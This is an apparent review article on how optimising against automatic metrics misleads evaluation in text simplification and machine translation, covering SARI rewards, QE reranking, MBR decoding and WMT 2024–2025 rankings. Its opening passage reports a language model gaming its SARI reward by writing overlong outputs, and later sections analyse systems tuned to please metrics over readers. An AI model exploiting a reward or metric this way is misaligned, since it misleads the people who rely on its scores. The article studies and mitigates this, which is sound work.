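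SARI has a different weakness as a reward because it can favour overlong outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) worked with a 7-billion-parameter language model that often kept writing until it reached the length limit. These outputs often scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut to a sensible length. The extra text lowered the deletion score but added words that happened to match the human simplification.

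To stop the model from learning this behaviour, they multiplied the reward by a length penalty. An output could exceed the human simplification by up to five words without penalty. Beyond that, the multiplier was exp(−4 × excess words / reference length). For a 12-word reference, six extra words cut the reward by 86%, and twelve cut it by 98%. They also subtracted 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model copied a source that the human had changed.

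The share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5% during training. After training on English data, the model's SARI score rose from 47.75 to 50.41 on a Catalan version of the training benchmark, and from 43.31 to 44.50 on 304 expert simplifications from another source. Versions trained on Catalan or Spanish translations of the data improved on the first benchmark but not significantly on the second.

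The second benchmark is the better test, because sentences in the first could also appear in the training data with a different human simplification. But both results use SARI, which was also the reward, and Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues acknowledge that it correlates poorly with human judgements. They used it only because Catalan has no reference-free simplification metric. The results show that the model stopped overwriting and moved closer to the human simplifications, but not whether readers would find its output easier to read.

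### The case for structural measures

Some users need text at a stated readability level, and a structural measure can check this directly. *Taming CATS* (2026), for example, instructs a language model to rewrite a text to a given Flesch-Kincaid grade, such as 4.0 for a source at 4.8, and the formula can then be used to check exactly whether the output meets the instruction. But the grade is only a proxy for whether people will understand the text, and Tanprasert and Kauchak say that no study has shown that it affects actual comprehension.

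Structural measures are also easy to inspect. The grade's two components show that Hybrid lowered it almost entirely by shortening sentences, as its words averaged 1.33 syllables, compared with 1.35 in the source. A single learned score cannot be broken down this way. Calculating the grade takes very little computation and requires neither references nor human ratings, although tree depth depends on a parser that may analyse broken sentences incorrectly. Because the formula shares no training data with learned estimators, their errors are less likely to coincide.

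A structural measure is therefore more useful as a limit than as a score to maximise. A developer could sample many rewrites, discard those outside the required grade range, and keep the one that an estimator rates highest for meaning. Lowering the grade further within that range would then not improve a rewrite's chance of being chosen. But the estimator would become the target metric, so someone would still have to compare a sample of the chosen rewrites with their sources to check whether anything important was missing.

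## Picking translations by one metric, then asking human raters

A quality estimator needs only the source and a candidate translation, as Deutsch, Dror and Roth noted in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022). Anyone can turn an estimator into a translation system by searching for the candidate with the highest score. A reference-based metric doesn't allow this direct search, because no human reference exists when the system translates.

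They tried the search with three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so beam search with that model finds an output close to the highest-scoring one. For COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET, they reranked candidate translations from a WMT 2019 system. For QuestEval, which scores summaries, they built each summary by repeatedly adding the document sentence that raised the score most. Each search beat every existing system on the metric it optimised. In German–English translation, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But the optimised outputs were often average or worse under reference-based metrics such as BLEURT.

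One of their examples is "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater", which says that a man isn't ill but has quite a hangover. "Kater" can also mean "cat", and in the translation found by the search he has "only one powerful cat". That translation scored −0.4 on Prism-src, while the human reference scored −1.6 (higher is better).

Deutsch and colleagues argue that scoring systems with a reference-free metric amounts to comparing their translations with the output that the metric scores highest. For Prism-src and COMET-QE, a system's score correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with its similarity to the high-scoring outputs found by their search. They recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how systems behave, not to measure progress. But good translations tend to resemble one another, so even an accurate metric would produce some correlation. Deutsch and colleagues also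 mention an earlier study that found no evidence that such similarity distorted Prism-src's ranking of systems. They judged quality with other metrics because a fair human comparison would have required rating all the older systems again.

### Seventeen metrics and one translation model

Two years later, Kovacs and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings for translations selected by many metrics. They prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, with five example translations and drew 128 samples for each sentence. They selected translations with 17 metrics, using MBR decoding for the 12 reference-based ones and reranking for the five quality estimators. Three of the 17 are versions of COMET for African or Indian languages, which they applied only to those languages. The baseline was greedy decoding, which was still partly influenced by a metric because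 the examples in the prompt came from pairs with a perfect MetricX-QE score.

Every metric gave its highest average score to the translations selected with that same metric. This is true by definition for a quality estimator, but it is an empirical result for a reference-based metric, which compares translations with the other samples during selection and with a human reference during evaluation.

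The next table shows how reranking with MetricX-QE affected scores on the other metrics, averaged over 14 language pairs. "XXL" marks the largest version of a metric, and sentBLEU is BLEU calculated for single sentences.

| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | MetricX-QE reranking |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE error (target, lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.349 |
| MetricX error (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.899 |
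| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| sentBLEU | 26.4 | 17.6 |

The target error fell by 70%. Of the 13 other metrics that cover all the languages, six improved and seven got worse, all by statistically significant amounts. A developer who checked the result with XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL would have reported an improvement, but one who used COMET22 and chrF would have reported a decline.

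### Human ratings of the selected translations

For the human evaluation, Kovacs and colleagues took 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese to English, and English to German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam. Raters marked errors under the MQM protocol, which gives scores from 0 to 25, where lower is better. The same rater assessed all versions of a given segment, so a strict rater was equally strict with all of them. Because of the cost, the evaluation covered only eight of the 17 metrics, three of them in two language pairs.

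Averaged over all six pairs, MetricX-QE reranking had an error score of 1.77, significantly worse than the 1.52 for greedy decoding. MBR decoding with MetricX scored 1.59, which was not significantly different from greedy. Within single language pairs, six selections were significantly worse than greedy:

| Metric used for selection | Direction | Greedy error | Error after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
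| MetricX | Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.04 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | English to German | 2.22 | 2.96 |
| AfriCOMET-QE | English to Swahili | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| MetricX-QE | English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 2.60 |
| IndicCOMET | English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 2.29 |

The study contains 24 comparisons between selection by a single metric and greedy decoding, each in one language pair. Selection had the worse average in 18 of them, significantly so in six, and was never significantly better. If selection made no difference, we would expect fewer than one significantly worse result at the 5% level. The comparisons are not independent, because all those in a language pair share a baseline, but six is far more than expected.

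The lack of significant gains is weaker evidence, because a sample of 400 segments can be too small to detect even fairly large differences. In English–German, XCOMET-XXL's selections were 0.52 points worse than greedy decoding, and that gap was not significant. A modest real gain from one of the metrics could also have gone undetected.

A metric's ordinary correlation with the raters' scores did not show when its selections would be poor. MetricX's Kendall's tau with the MQM scores was highest in Chinese–English (0.252), the pair of the six where its selections were significantly worse than greedy decoding. One reason may be that such correlations pool translations of different sentences.

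### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

Kovacs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Chinese sentence from a customer's account of an order. The customer has phoned to ask whether the goods have been sent, and the next sentence means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL chose the same translation, according to which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Here are the scores for that translation, two others and the greedy output:

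| Wording | MQM points | MetricX error | MetricX-QE error | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't have it in stock yet" | 11 | 0.259 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.70 |
| "was not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| "hadn't shipped it" | 0 | 0.438 | 0.49 | 0.997 | 0.78 |
| "not yet" (greedy) | 1 | 0.659 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.83 |

Ten of the first version's 11 points were for accuracy. The MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scores in the table use the human reference, yet the wrong translation still has the best score on both. A developer who selected with MetricX and checked with XCOMET-XXL would have seen a perfect score. But CometKiwi23-XXL scored the wrong translation well below the other three.

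The same shift appears in the averages. MQM raters classify each error, and Kovacs and colleagues report separate scores for accuracy, for fluency, and for everything else, which covers style, terminology and local conventions:

| Selection | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |

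Selection with either metric reduced "other" errors but increased accuracy errors by more. Accuracy was worse than with greedy decoding in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The evidence for better fluency is weaker. Kovacs and colleagues say that single-metric selection generally improves fluency in the two language pairs with plentiful training data. It did so in Chinese–English for all five metrics tested, but in English–German only two of the five gave fewer fluency errors than greedy decoding, and CometKiwi23-XXL gave clearly more (0.75 against 0.46).

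One explanation they offer is that MetricX, as used here, compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source. If many samples contain the same fluent mistake, MBR decoding will favour it. This could explain the stock error, but it can't explain the results for MetricX-QE, which takes the source as input. Translations picked with MetricX-QE still had more accuracy errors than those picked with MetricX, so the estimator itself must have missed or underweighted those errors.

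The seller example also shows a drawback of having only one rater per segment. A different selection rule picked a version saying that the item "is not yet ready". The rater gave it five accuracy points, but gave none to the version saying that it "was not ready yet". Such inconsistencies should largely cancel out over hundreds of segments, but they matter more for single examples and for small differences between averages. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that several raters per translation would have been better.

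### Selecting by average rank

Since CometKiwi23-XXL scored the wrong translation low, combining it with the two metrics that chose that translation might have prevented the mistake. Kovacs and colleagues tested several such ensembles. Their main rule ranks all the candidates separately by each metric, with 0 for the best, and selects the candidate with the lowest average rank. Applied to the three non-greedy translations in the seller table, it works as follows:

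| Wording | MetricX | MetricX-QE | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't have it in stock yet" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| "was not ready yet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "hadn't shipped it" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The second translation wins although only one of the four metrics ranks it first. The wrong translation ranks first on two metrics but last on the other two, which gives it a worse combined rank. Ranks can combine metrics with different scales, but they ignore the size of the differences, so XCOMET-XXL's gap of 0.002 between the first two translations counts as much as CometKiwi23-XXL's gap of 0.09 between the second and third.

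In the human evaluation, broad ensembles did better than greedy decoding. The table compares them with the single metrics. The human scores cover six language pairs, and the automatic scores cover 14.

| Selection | Human error score | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| MetricX | 1.59 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
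| MetricX-QE, then MetricX | 1.53 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 50.7 |
| Ten metrics | 1.27 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 57.4 |
| Five metrics, none lexical | 1.28 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 56.1 |
| MetricX-QE, then four metrics | 1.27 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 55.1 |

(The last three add the regional versions of COMET for African and Indian languages.)

All three broad ensembles beat greedy decoding with high statistical significance. Their advantage of about 0.25 points equals one fewer minor error in every four segments. The ten-metric ensemble had a better average than greedy decoding in all six language pairs, but the difference was individually significant only for Swahili and Malayalam, and it was 0.07 for Chinese–English. Most of the ensemble's advantage came from the "other" category, where errors fell from 0.43 to 0.28. Accuracy errors fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

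Combining MetricX-QE with MetricX gave no improvement over greedy decoding. The two metrics belong to the same family, so they probably share many errors. Kovacs and colleagues argue that the broad ensembles succeeded because their members had different biases.

The automatic scores in the table would have been a poor guide to these results. None of the selection rules uses XCOMET-XXL, so a careful developer might choose it as a separate check. It scored MetricX selection slightly higher than the ten-metric ensemble, but the raters found clearly fewer errors in the ensemble's output. chrF fell for two ensembles that the raters found better than greedy decoding. COMET22 rose for exactly the three selections that the raters preferred, but some rise was inevitable because all three ensembles include it.

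Ensembles need a lot of computation because they repeat the 16,384 comparisons of MBR decoding for every reference-based metric. The two-step versions first use MetricX-QE to cut the 128 candidates to 32, which leaves 1,024 comparisons per metric for the second step. With four metrics in that step, the total computation is still about a quarter of that for ordinary MBR decoding with one metric, and raters gave the translations the same average score as those from the ten-metric ensemble.

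Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, call ensembles an external workaround and propose a remedy that needs only one metric. MBR decoding fills a table with the score of every candidate (rows) against every sample used as a reference (columns). Their method splits this table into simple patterns, keeps the few that explain most of the variation, and discards the rest as noise before averaging each row. They report substantial gains on a range of automatic metrics. The method should remove erratic scores in individual comparisons, but it seems less suited to removing systematic bias. If a metric gives a fluent candidate the same bonus in every comparison, the whole row rises, which is the kind of simple pattern the method would keep.

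### Earlier studies and the improved baseline

Kovacs and colleagues list three earlier studies in which human raters preferred MBR decoding or QE reranking to greedy decoding: two by Freitag and colleagues (2022 and 2023) and one by Tomani and colleagues (2023). Markus Freitag is an author of all three and of the Kovacs study, so the conflict isn't between rival groups.

Their main explanation is that the baseline has improved. Older translation models often produced awkward sentences, which selection by a metric could remove. Modern language models already write fluently, so there is less to gain, and the loss of accuracy now outweighs it. As evidence, they note that greedy decoding did better than the human references (1.52 against 1.80), whereas raters in the earlier studies had preferred the references. Chinese–English was an exception, where the references did better (2.42 against 2.56).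 Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that poor references could also explain the reversal. They considered unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social-media posts, as another possible cause but found no clear effect.

If the explanation is right, selection should help most where the baseline is weakest, but the study's language pairs don't show this. MetricX selection did the most harm in Chinese–English, where greedy decoding had its highest error score, and had its best result in English–Hindi, where greedy decoding had its lowest. This is not strong evidence against the explanation, because the pairs differ in their texts and raters, so a score of 2 may not mean the same thing in each. Comparing models of different strength on the same text would be a better test.

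### Tests with newer models

The closest thing to such a test is by Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They drew up to 1,024 translations per segment from five sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, and used the 2022 version of CometKiwi to choose one. For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments per model size under the ESA protocol, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

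| Model size (billion parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 by CometKiwi | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selecting translations with a single estimator improved the average at every model size, and the two strongest models gained least, which fits the idea that better baselines leave less room for improvement. But the gains for the largest models are uncertain. If the difference between the two versions varied across segments with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 50 segments would have a standard error of 2.8, so a gain of 5.2 would fall just short of significance.

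The two studies also use different baselines. Tan and colleagues compare the selected translation with a random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues compare it with greedy decoding. Greedy translations are probably better than typical samples, so the same method could improve on a random sample and still lose to greedy decoding. The two sets of ratings may therefore not conflict. An experiment would settle this if the same raters scored a random sample, the greedy output, a single metric's choice and an ensemble's choice, all from one current model.

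Marmonier and colleagues found weaker agreement on DeepSeek-R1's output, which may be another reason why gains are smaller with strong models. If estimators also track quality less closely among a strong system's candidates for one sentence, the best-of-n model predicts a smaller gain.

In newer studies, the gains still spread unevenly across metrics, though these studies rely on automatic scores and so can't settle the dispute. Soetedjo and colleagues tested M2M100, an older and much smaller translation model, on English–German. Compared with output sampled without any metric, MBR decoding with COMET over 256 candidates raised COMET by 8.0 points, CometKiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by only 0.5, while BLEU fell by 0.5.

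*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) extends reranking to whole documents, which Kovacs and colleagues left out partly because the metrics can process only a limited amount of text. It reports better BLEURT scores than standard decoding across several estimators and translation models. BLEURT is a somewhat stricter check here than XCOMET would be, because BLEURT scores fell when Kovacs and colleagues reranked single segments with MetricX-QE or any of the three versions of CometKiwi. But BLEURT is still a learned metric, so higher scores alone can't show that readers would find the documents more accurate.

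Tan and colleagues also found a case in which selection clearly failed. On English–Icelandic, a language pair with little training data, most of the Qwen2.5 models translated badly and sometimes slipped into Chinese. In one example, a passage about the oversight of jails, these were the CometKiwi scores of the best candidate as the pool grew:

| Candidates | CometKiwi score | Selected translation |
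|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | garbled Icelandic |
| 16 | 0.357 | garbled Icelandic with some English |
| 256 | 0.414 | Icelandic and Chinese mixed |
| 1,024 | 0.804 | almost entirely Chinese |

CometKiwi's input includes the source and the translation but not the target language, so a fluent Chinese translation can score far above one in broken Icelandic. In this example, the problem had not appeared with 16 candidates, but with 1,024, a candidate in the wrong language scored highest by a wide margin, much as in the calculation with rare, high-scoring flaws.

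The other learned metrics did not reveal the failure, as all of them rose steadily with the number of candidates, including those that compared the output with an Icelandic reference. chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest, because Chinese characters match nothing in an Icelandic text. But on English–Japanese, the lexical metrics had not shown a gain that the annotators confirmed, and in the Kovacs study chrF fell for two ensembles that the raters preferred. A fall in a lexical metric is therefore a reason to read some of the selected translations, but it doesn't by itself show that selection has made them worse.

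## Translation competitions where the automatic winner was not the human winner

Kovacs and colleagues kept one translation model fixed and varied only the metric that picked its output, whereas the yearly WMT competition compares finished systems that developers could tune however they liked. Teams translate texts they have not seen before, and the organisers add translations from general-purpose language models and public online services. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers ranked the entries first with automatic metrics and then with human ratings, which count as the official result. Each year, one system dominated the automatic ranking but not the human one.

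The organisers also used the automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose which systems people would rate, because there were too many to rate them all. In 2024 they chose 10 to 15 systems per language pair. They dropped proprietary systems outside the top third and open ones outside the top two-thirds, and stopped at the first large gap in AutoRank. In 2025, with 60 systems, they took the eight best "constrained" entries (open models of at most 20 billion parameters) and then the best of the rest, usually until they had 18. Entries that missed the cut kept their AutoRank position as their official result. A good system that scored far too low on the metrics could therefore go unnoticed, and the two rankings can only be compared for systems that scored fairly well on them.

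### Calculating AutoRank

The 2024 calculation begins with each system's average score on each metric over the test set. If x is that average and N the number of systems, then

scaled score = 1 + (N − 1) × (best − x) / (best − worst)

The best system on a metric gets 1, the worst gets N, and the others fall in between in proportion to their scores. AutoRank is the average of a system's scaled scores. Here is an invented example with four systems and two metrics:

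| System | MetricX error | CometKiwi | Scaled MetricX | Scaled CometKiwi | AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.74 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.72 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| D | 5.0 | 0.65 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

System A wins, but only because of D's score. If D's MetricX error were 11 instead of 5, the rescaled gap between A and B on that metric would shrink to 0.17. B's AutoRank would then be 1.08, ahead of A's 1.15, although neither system had changed.

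The organisers therefore changed the scaling in 2025. For each metric, they subtracted the median system's score and divided by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile, which makes very bad systems less influential. They then averaged the results and rescaled them so that the best average became 1 and the worst became N. An AutoRank of 1.0 meant first place, or very nearly, on every metric in 2024, but in 2025 it means only the best average.

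### Unbabel's system in 2024

Unbabel-Tower70B, from the translation company Unbabel, had an AutoRank of 1.0 in all 11 language pairs. But in the human ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine pairs and Tower70B won eight (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

Here a system "wins" a language pair if, ignoring the human translations, it belongs to the top group of systems that the ratings could not cleanly separate. Claude won nine pairs, the eight that Tower70B won plus Icelandic. In seven of the nine pairs with ESA ratings, Tower70B scored within 1.4 points of the best system on the 100-point scale, and in English–Czech it was the best system. It fell clearly short in Spanish (88.9 against 93.4 for the leader) and Icelandic (80.2 against 84.3). Tower70B was strong, as its metric scores indicated, but it beat the other systems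 less consistently than those scores suggested.

The organisers suggest that this happened because they had ranked systems with "the same metric (COMET)" that Unbabel used in MBR decoding. But their description of AutoRank lists the reference-based MetricX-23-XL and the quality estimator CometKiwi-DA-XL, not the standard COMET. MBR decoding needs a reference-based metric, so Unbabel probably used a different member of the COMET family from the one in AutoRank. This is still metric interference, but weaker than the organisers' wording implies.

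The overlap also cannot explain the whole lead, because an AutoRank of 1.0 required Tower70B to be at or very near the top on MetricX too. Either MetricX shares some of COMET's errors or much of the lead was real. The human ratings are compatible with a mixture of the two. Pombal and colleagues later used the WMT24 data to test MINTADJUST, a method for correcting this kind of bias.

### A warning and five metrics in 2025

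The next year's automatic results came with a warning. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) cautioned that the ranking might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding, and said that they were releasing it only to help teams write their papers. To reduce the bias, they had raised the number of metrics to five:

- CometKiwi-XL, a quality estimator
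- MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL, both used with a reference where one existed
- GEMBA-ESA, a prompt that asks a language model to rate a translation in the style of ESA, with GPT-4.1 as one judge and Command A as another

They acknowledged that this was only a partial remedy, because learned metrics often correlate highly with one another and some teams had already used GEMBA-ESA as a training reward. They used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that these learned metrics work.

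Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, sorted the competing translations of each paragraph into tenths by their scores on each of the five metrics. For 24% of the translations, two of the metrics placed the translation at least six tenths apart. In the most common large disagreement, XCOMET placed the translation highest of the five metrics and the Command A judge placed it lowest.

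Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first by AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT shared the top ranks only in Italian and Korean, but it was second or third among the systems in five other pairs and was the best constrained entry in ten. This is a very good result for a model of its size, though much weaker than its automatic ranking.

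The individual scores show which metrics were responsible. The next table gives some of the English–Czech results. The last row, calculated from the published scores of all 19 systems that people rated, shows how often each metric put two systems in the same order as the human ratings (with metric ties counted as half):

| System | Human score | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (higher is better) | GPT-4.1 judge |
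|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 87.1 | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 |
| Claude 4 | 79.6 | 0.606 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 83.0 |
| Laniqo | 66.1 | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 |
| *Pairs in human order* | – | 62% | 66% | 70% | 91% |

Shy-hunyuan-MT scored highest on all three trained metrics, but both language-model judges ranked Gemini and GPT-4.1 above it. Laniqo's developers reported using MBR decoding and quality estimation, and its XCOMET score was the second highest of the 19 systems. Human raters ranked it 17th, and both language-model judges ranked it last. Laniqo also scored well above Claude on all three trained metrics, although human raters scored Claude 13.5 points higher.

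The Command A judge agreed with people on 90% of pairs, almost as often as GPT-4.1. But these results cover one language pair, and a single annotator rated all the Czech translations. The judges' advantage may also shrink as more teams train on them. The percentages are imprecise because there were 19 systems, many of them close together, though rounding is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points or more between the judges and the trained metrics.

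### Explaining the largest rank changes

Other systems moved much further than Shy-hunyuan-MT did in Czech. The positions below count only the systems that people rated and leave out the human translations:

| System | Direction | AutoRank position | Human position | Reported methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenyiil | English to Egyptian Arabic | 2 | 16 (tied) | preference tuning, MBR, QE |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 12 (tied) | preference tuning, reinforcement learning |
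| In2x | English to Japanese | 2 | 12 | further pre-training, MBR |
| Laniqo | English to Italian | 10 | 18 | preference tuning, MBR, QE |
| KIKIS | English to Japanese | 6 | 13 (tied) | fine-tuned base model, reasoning, several outputs combined |
| UvA-MT | English to Serbian | 5 | 12 | fine-tuning on synthetic data |
| Algharb | Czech to German | 19 | 12 | preference tuning, MBR, QE |
| Claude 4 | English to Chinese | 12 | 3 | prompted by the organisers |

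Shy-hunyuan-MT is the only one of these systems for which the organisers name the metrics used in training. Its developers used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with rewards from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with the language model DeepSeek V3 as judge. AutoRank included GEMBA with two other judges and a smaller version of XCOMET, so the training and evaluation metrics were closely related but not identical. Even in this case, Kocmi and colleagues say only that this may explain the discrepancy.

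The Wenyiil, In2x, Laniqo and Algharb teams used MBR decoding, quality estimation or both, but the organisers don't name the metrics in their summary. If a team used chrF or an estimator unrelated to the five in AutoRank, there would be little interference. The organisers also say that "at least some" of the other systems with similar shifts used metrics in training or reranking, but not which systems. KIKIS and UvA-MT each dropped seven places without reporting any metric in their decoding, although a metric could still have influenced the data their developers used.

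Systems that used a metric did not always rank lower with human raters than with AutoRank. Algharb, which combined MBR decoding with quality estimation, ranked seven places higher with human raters in Czech–German, and in English–Chinese it rose from fourth to first. Eight of the 18 systems rated in English–Japanese reported using MBR decoding or quality estimation. Of these, five ranked higher with human raters than with AutoRank, two ranked lower and one stayed in the same place. The large falls of Shy-hunyuan-MT, In2x and KIKIS partly explain the rises, because they pushed the other systems up, but the results still rule out a simple pattern in which metric users fall and the rest rise.

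Some of the largest changes have another likely cause. In English–Egyptian Arabic, human raters scored all seven AutoRank leaders below 35 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 at 77. The organisers observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and that quality estimators would probably miss this because they usually receive no target-language label. A system could make this mistake simply because its training data contained much more Modern Standard Arabic. Selection with a metric might make the problem worse by rewarding fluent standard Arabic, but the two rankings could disagree without any optimisation.

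The human ranking can also be wrong. In English–Serbian, the organisers asked for Cyrillic script, but about 96% of UvA-MT's words were in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian speakers also use. Raters marked every word in some of these segments as an error, and their scores for the same fault ranged from 90 to 10. A translation researcher later re-annotated 40 documents and found UvA-MT comparable to Claude 4, which had ranked seven places higher. Using the wrong script is a real failure to follow instructions, but it is not evidence of how UvA-MT's developers used metrics.

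### Two entries built on Command A

A rank gap alone therefore cannot show that a system exploited a metric. The entrants differ in their base models, training data, prompts and decoding, and any of these can please a metric more than a reader, or the reverse. The competition does, however, contain one comparison that removes some of these differences. The organisers prompted the language model Command A themselves, and a team also entered CommandA-WMT, a version of the same 111-billion-parameter model with additional training on preferences and synthetic data, a reasoning step and MBR decoding. People rated both in eight language pairs. Leaving out Maasai, where hardly any translation was usable, the results were:

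| Direction | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human, Command A | Human, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
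| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

Human raters found the tuned version clearly better in three language pairs and clearly worse in two, while the official rank ranges overlap in the other two, Italian and Korean. AutoRank (lower is better) improved in all seven pairs, including the two where the raters found the tuned version worse.

In Arabic, tuning cut the system's human score by more than half. CometKiwi, MetricX, XCOMET and the Command A judge still rated the tuned version better, and only the GPT-4.1 judge rated it worse, as the human raters did (75.4 against 80.0). The tuned version was in effect a descendant of Command A, which might have influenced that judge's rating. In Czech, human raters scored the tuned version higher, and all five metrics agreed.

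This comparison still can't separate the effect of MBR decoding from that of the additional training, because each team could choose only one primary submission. If teams submitted the same model twice, once with greedy decoding and once with MBR decoding, the human ratings would show how much of any gain in automatic scores was visible to readers. The competition already has the raters and metrics to do this. Without such pairs, its rankings are good evidence that automatic scores can mislead about heavily tuned systems, but much weaker evidence about why this happens.

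### Human evaluation of every entry in 2026

WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 competition would drop the preliminary automatic ranking used to select systems for human evaluation. People would instead evaluate every system except obviously broken ones. To keep this affordable, the organisers planned to sample weaker systems less and less as ratings came in. If early ratings are noisy, a system that is underrated at first could receive too few later ratings to correct the error, but the decision would still rest on human judgement.

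The organisers also replaced the earlier protocol with contrastive ESA, in which annotators judge translations of the same source against one another instead of scoring each in isolation. This should make small differences easier to notice and reduce the effect of some annotators being stricter than others. Reranking also involves choosing among candidate translations of one sentence, so contrastive ratings should be useful for testing whether a metric can make that choice well.

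The results are due at the conference in Budapest on 28–29 October 2026. *Pearmut* (2026), which presents the campaign's annotation tool, lists the findings paper as forthcoming under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Automatic and human ranks for 2026 cannot be compared until that paper appears or someone runs the metrics on the released translations.

*North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the AI company Cohere on its own translation model, offers an early comparison of the 2024 and 2026 test sets. Human annotators rated one system on both. For languages with plentiful training data, the 2024 set was much easier and nearly solved. Cohere argues that when real errors are this rare, differences in XCOMET scores depend more on the use of wording that the metric scores highly than on mistakes. That would make rankings from older test sets especially easy to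 distort by tuning. The two evaluations took place in different months with partly different annotators, so the size of the difference in difficulty is uncertain.

### References made from machine output

Reference-based metrics will be harder to apply to WMT's 2026 data than to earlier data, because many language pairs will have no reference. The existing references will be machine translations that people have post-edited or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. WMT calls the automatically selected ones pseudo-references.

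Post-editing favours the system that supplied the draft, as it did with DeepSeek-R1 in the French corpus. It can also preserve errors. If the draft mistranslates an ambiguous word and the editor overlooks it, systems that make the same mistake will match the reference, and a system that translates the word correctly will lose points. COMET would be unlikely to correct this because it relies heavily on the reference.

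Using a quality estimator to choose pseudo-references could favour systems optimised against that estimator, even on a lexical metric. Suppose the estimator picks the pseudo-reference for each segment from the competing translations, and systems A and B are equally good, each scoring 60 on chrF against an independent reference. If A reranks its output with the same estimator, the estimator will choose A's translations more often, say for 30% of segments compared with 10% for B. Each chosen translation scores 100 because it is compared with itself. If the other segments still average 60, A's score rises to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, and B's only to 64. A's eight-point lead would look like independent confirmation of its quality, but it would come from the estimator that A had optimised against.

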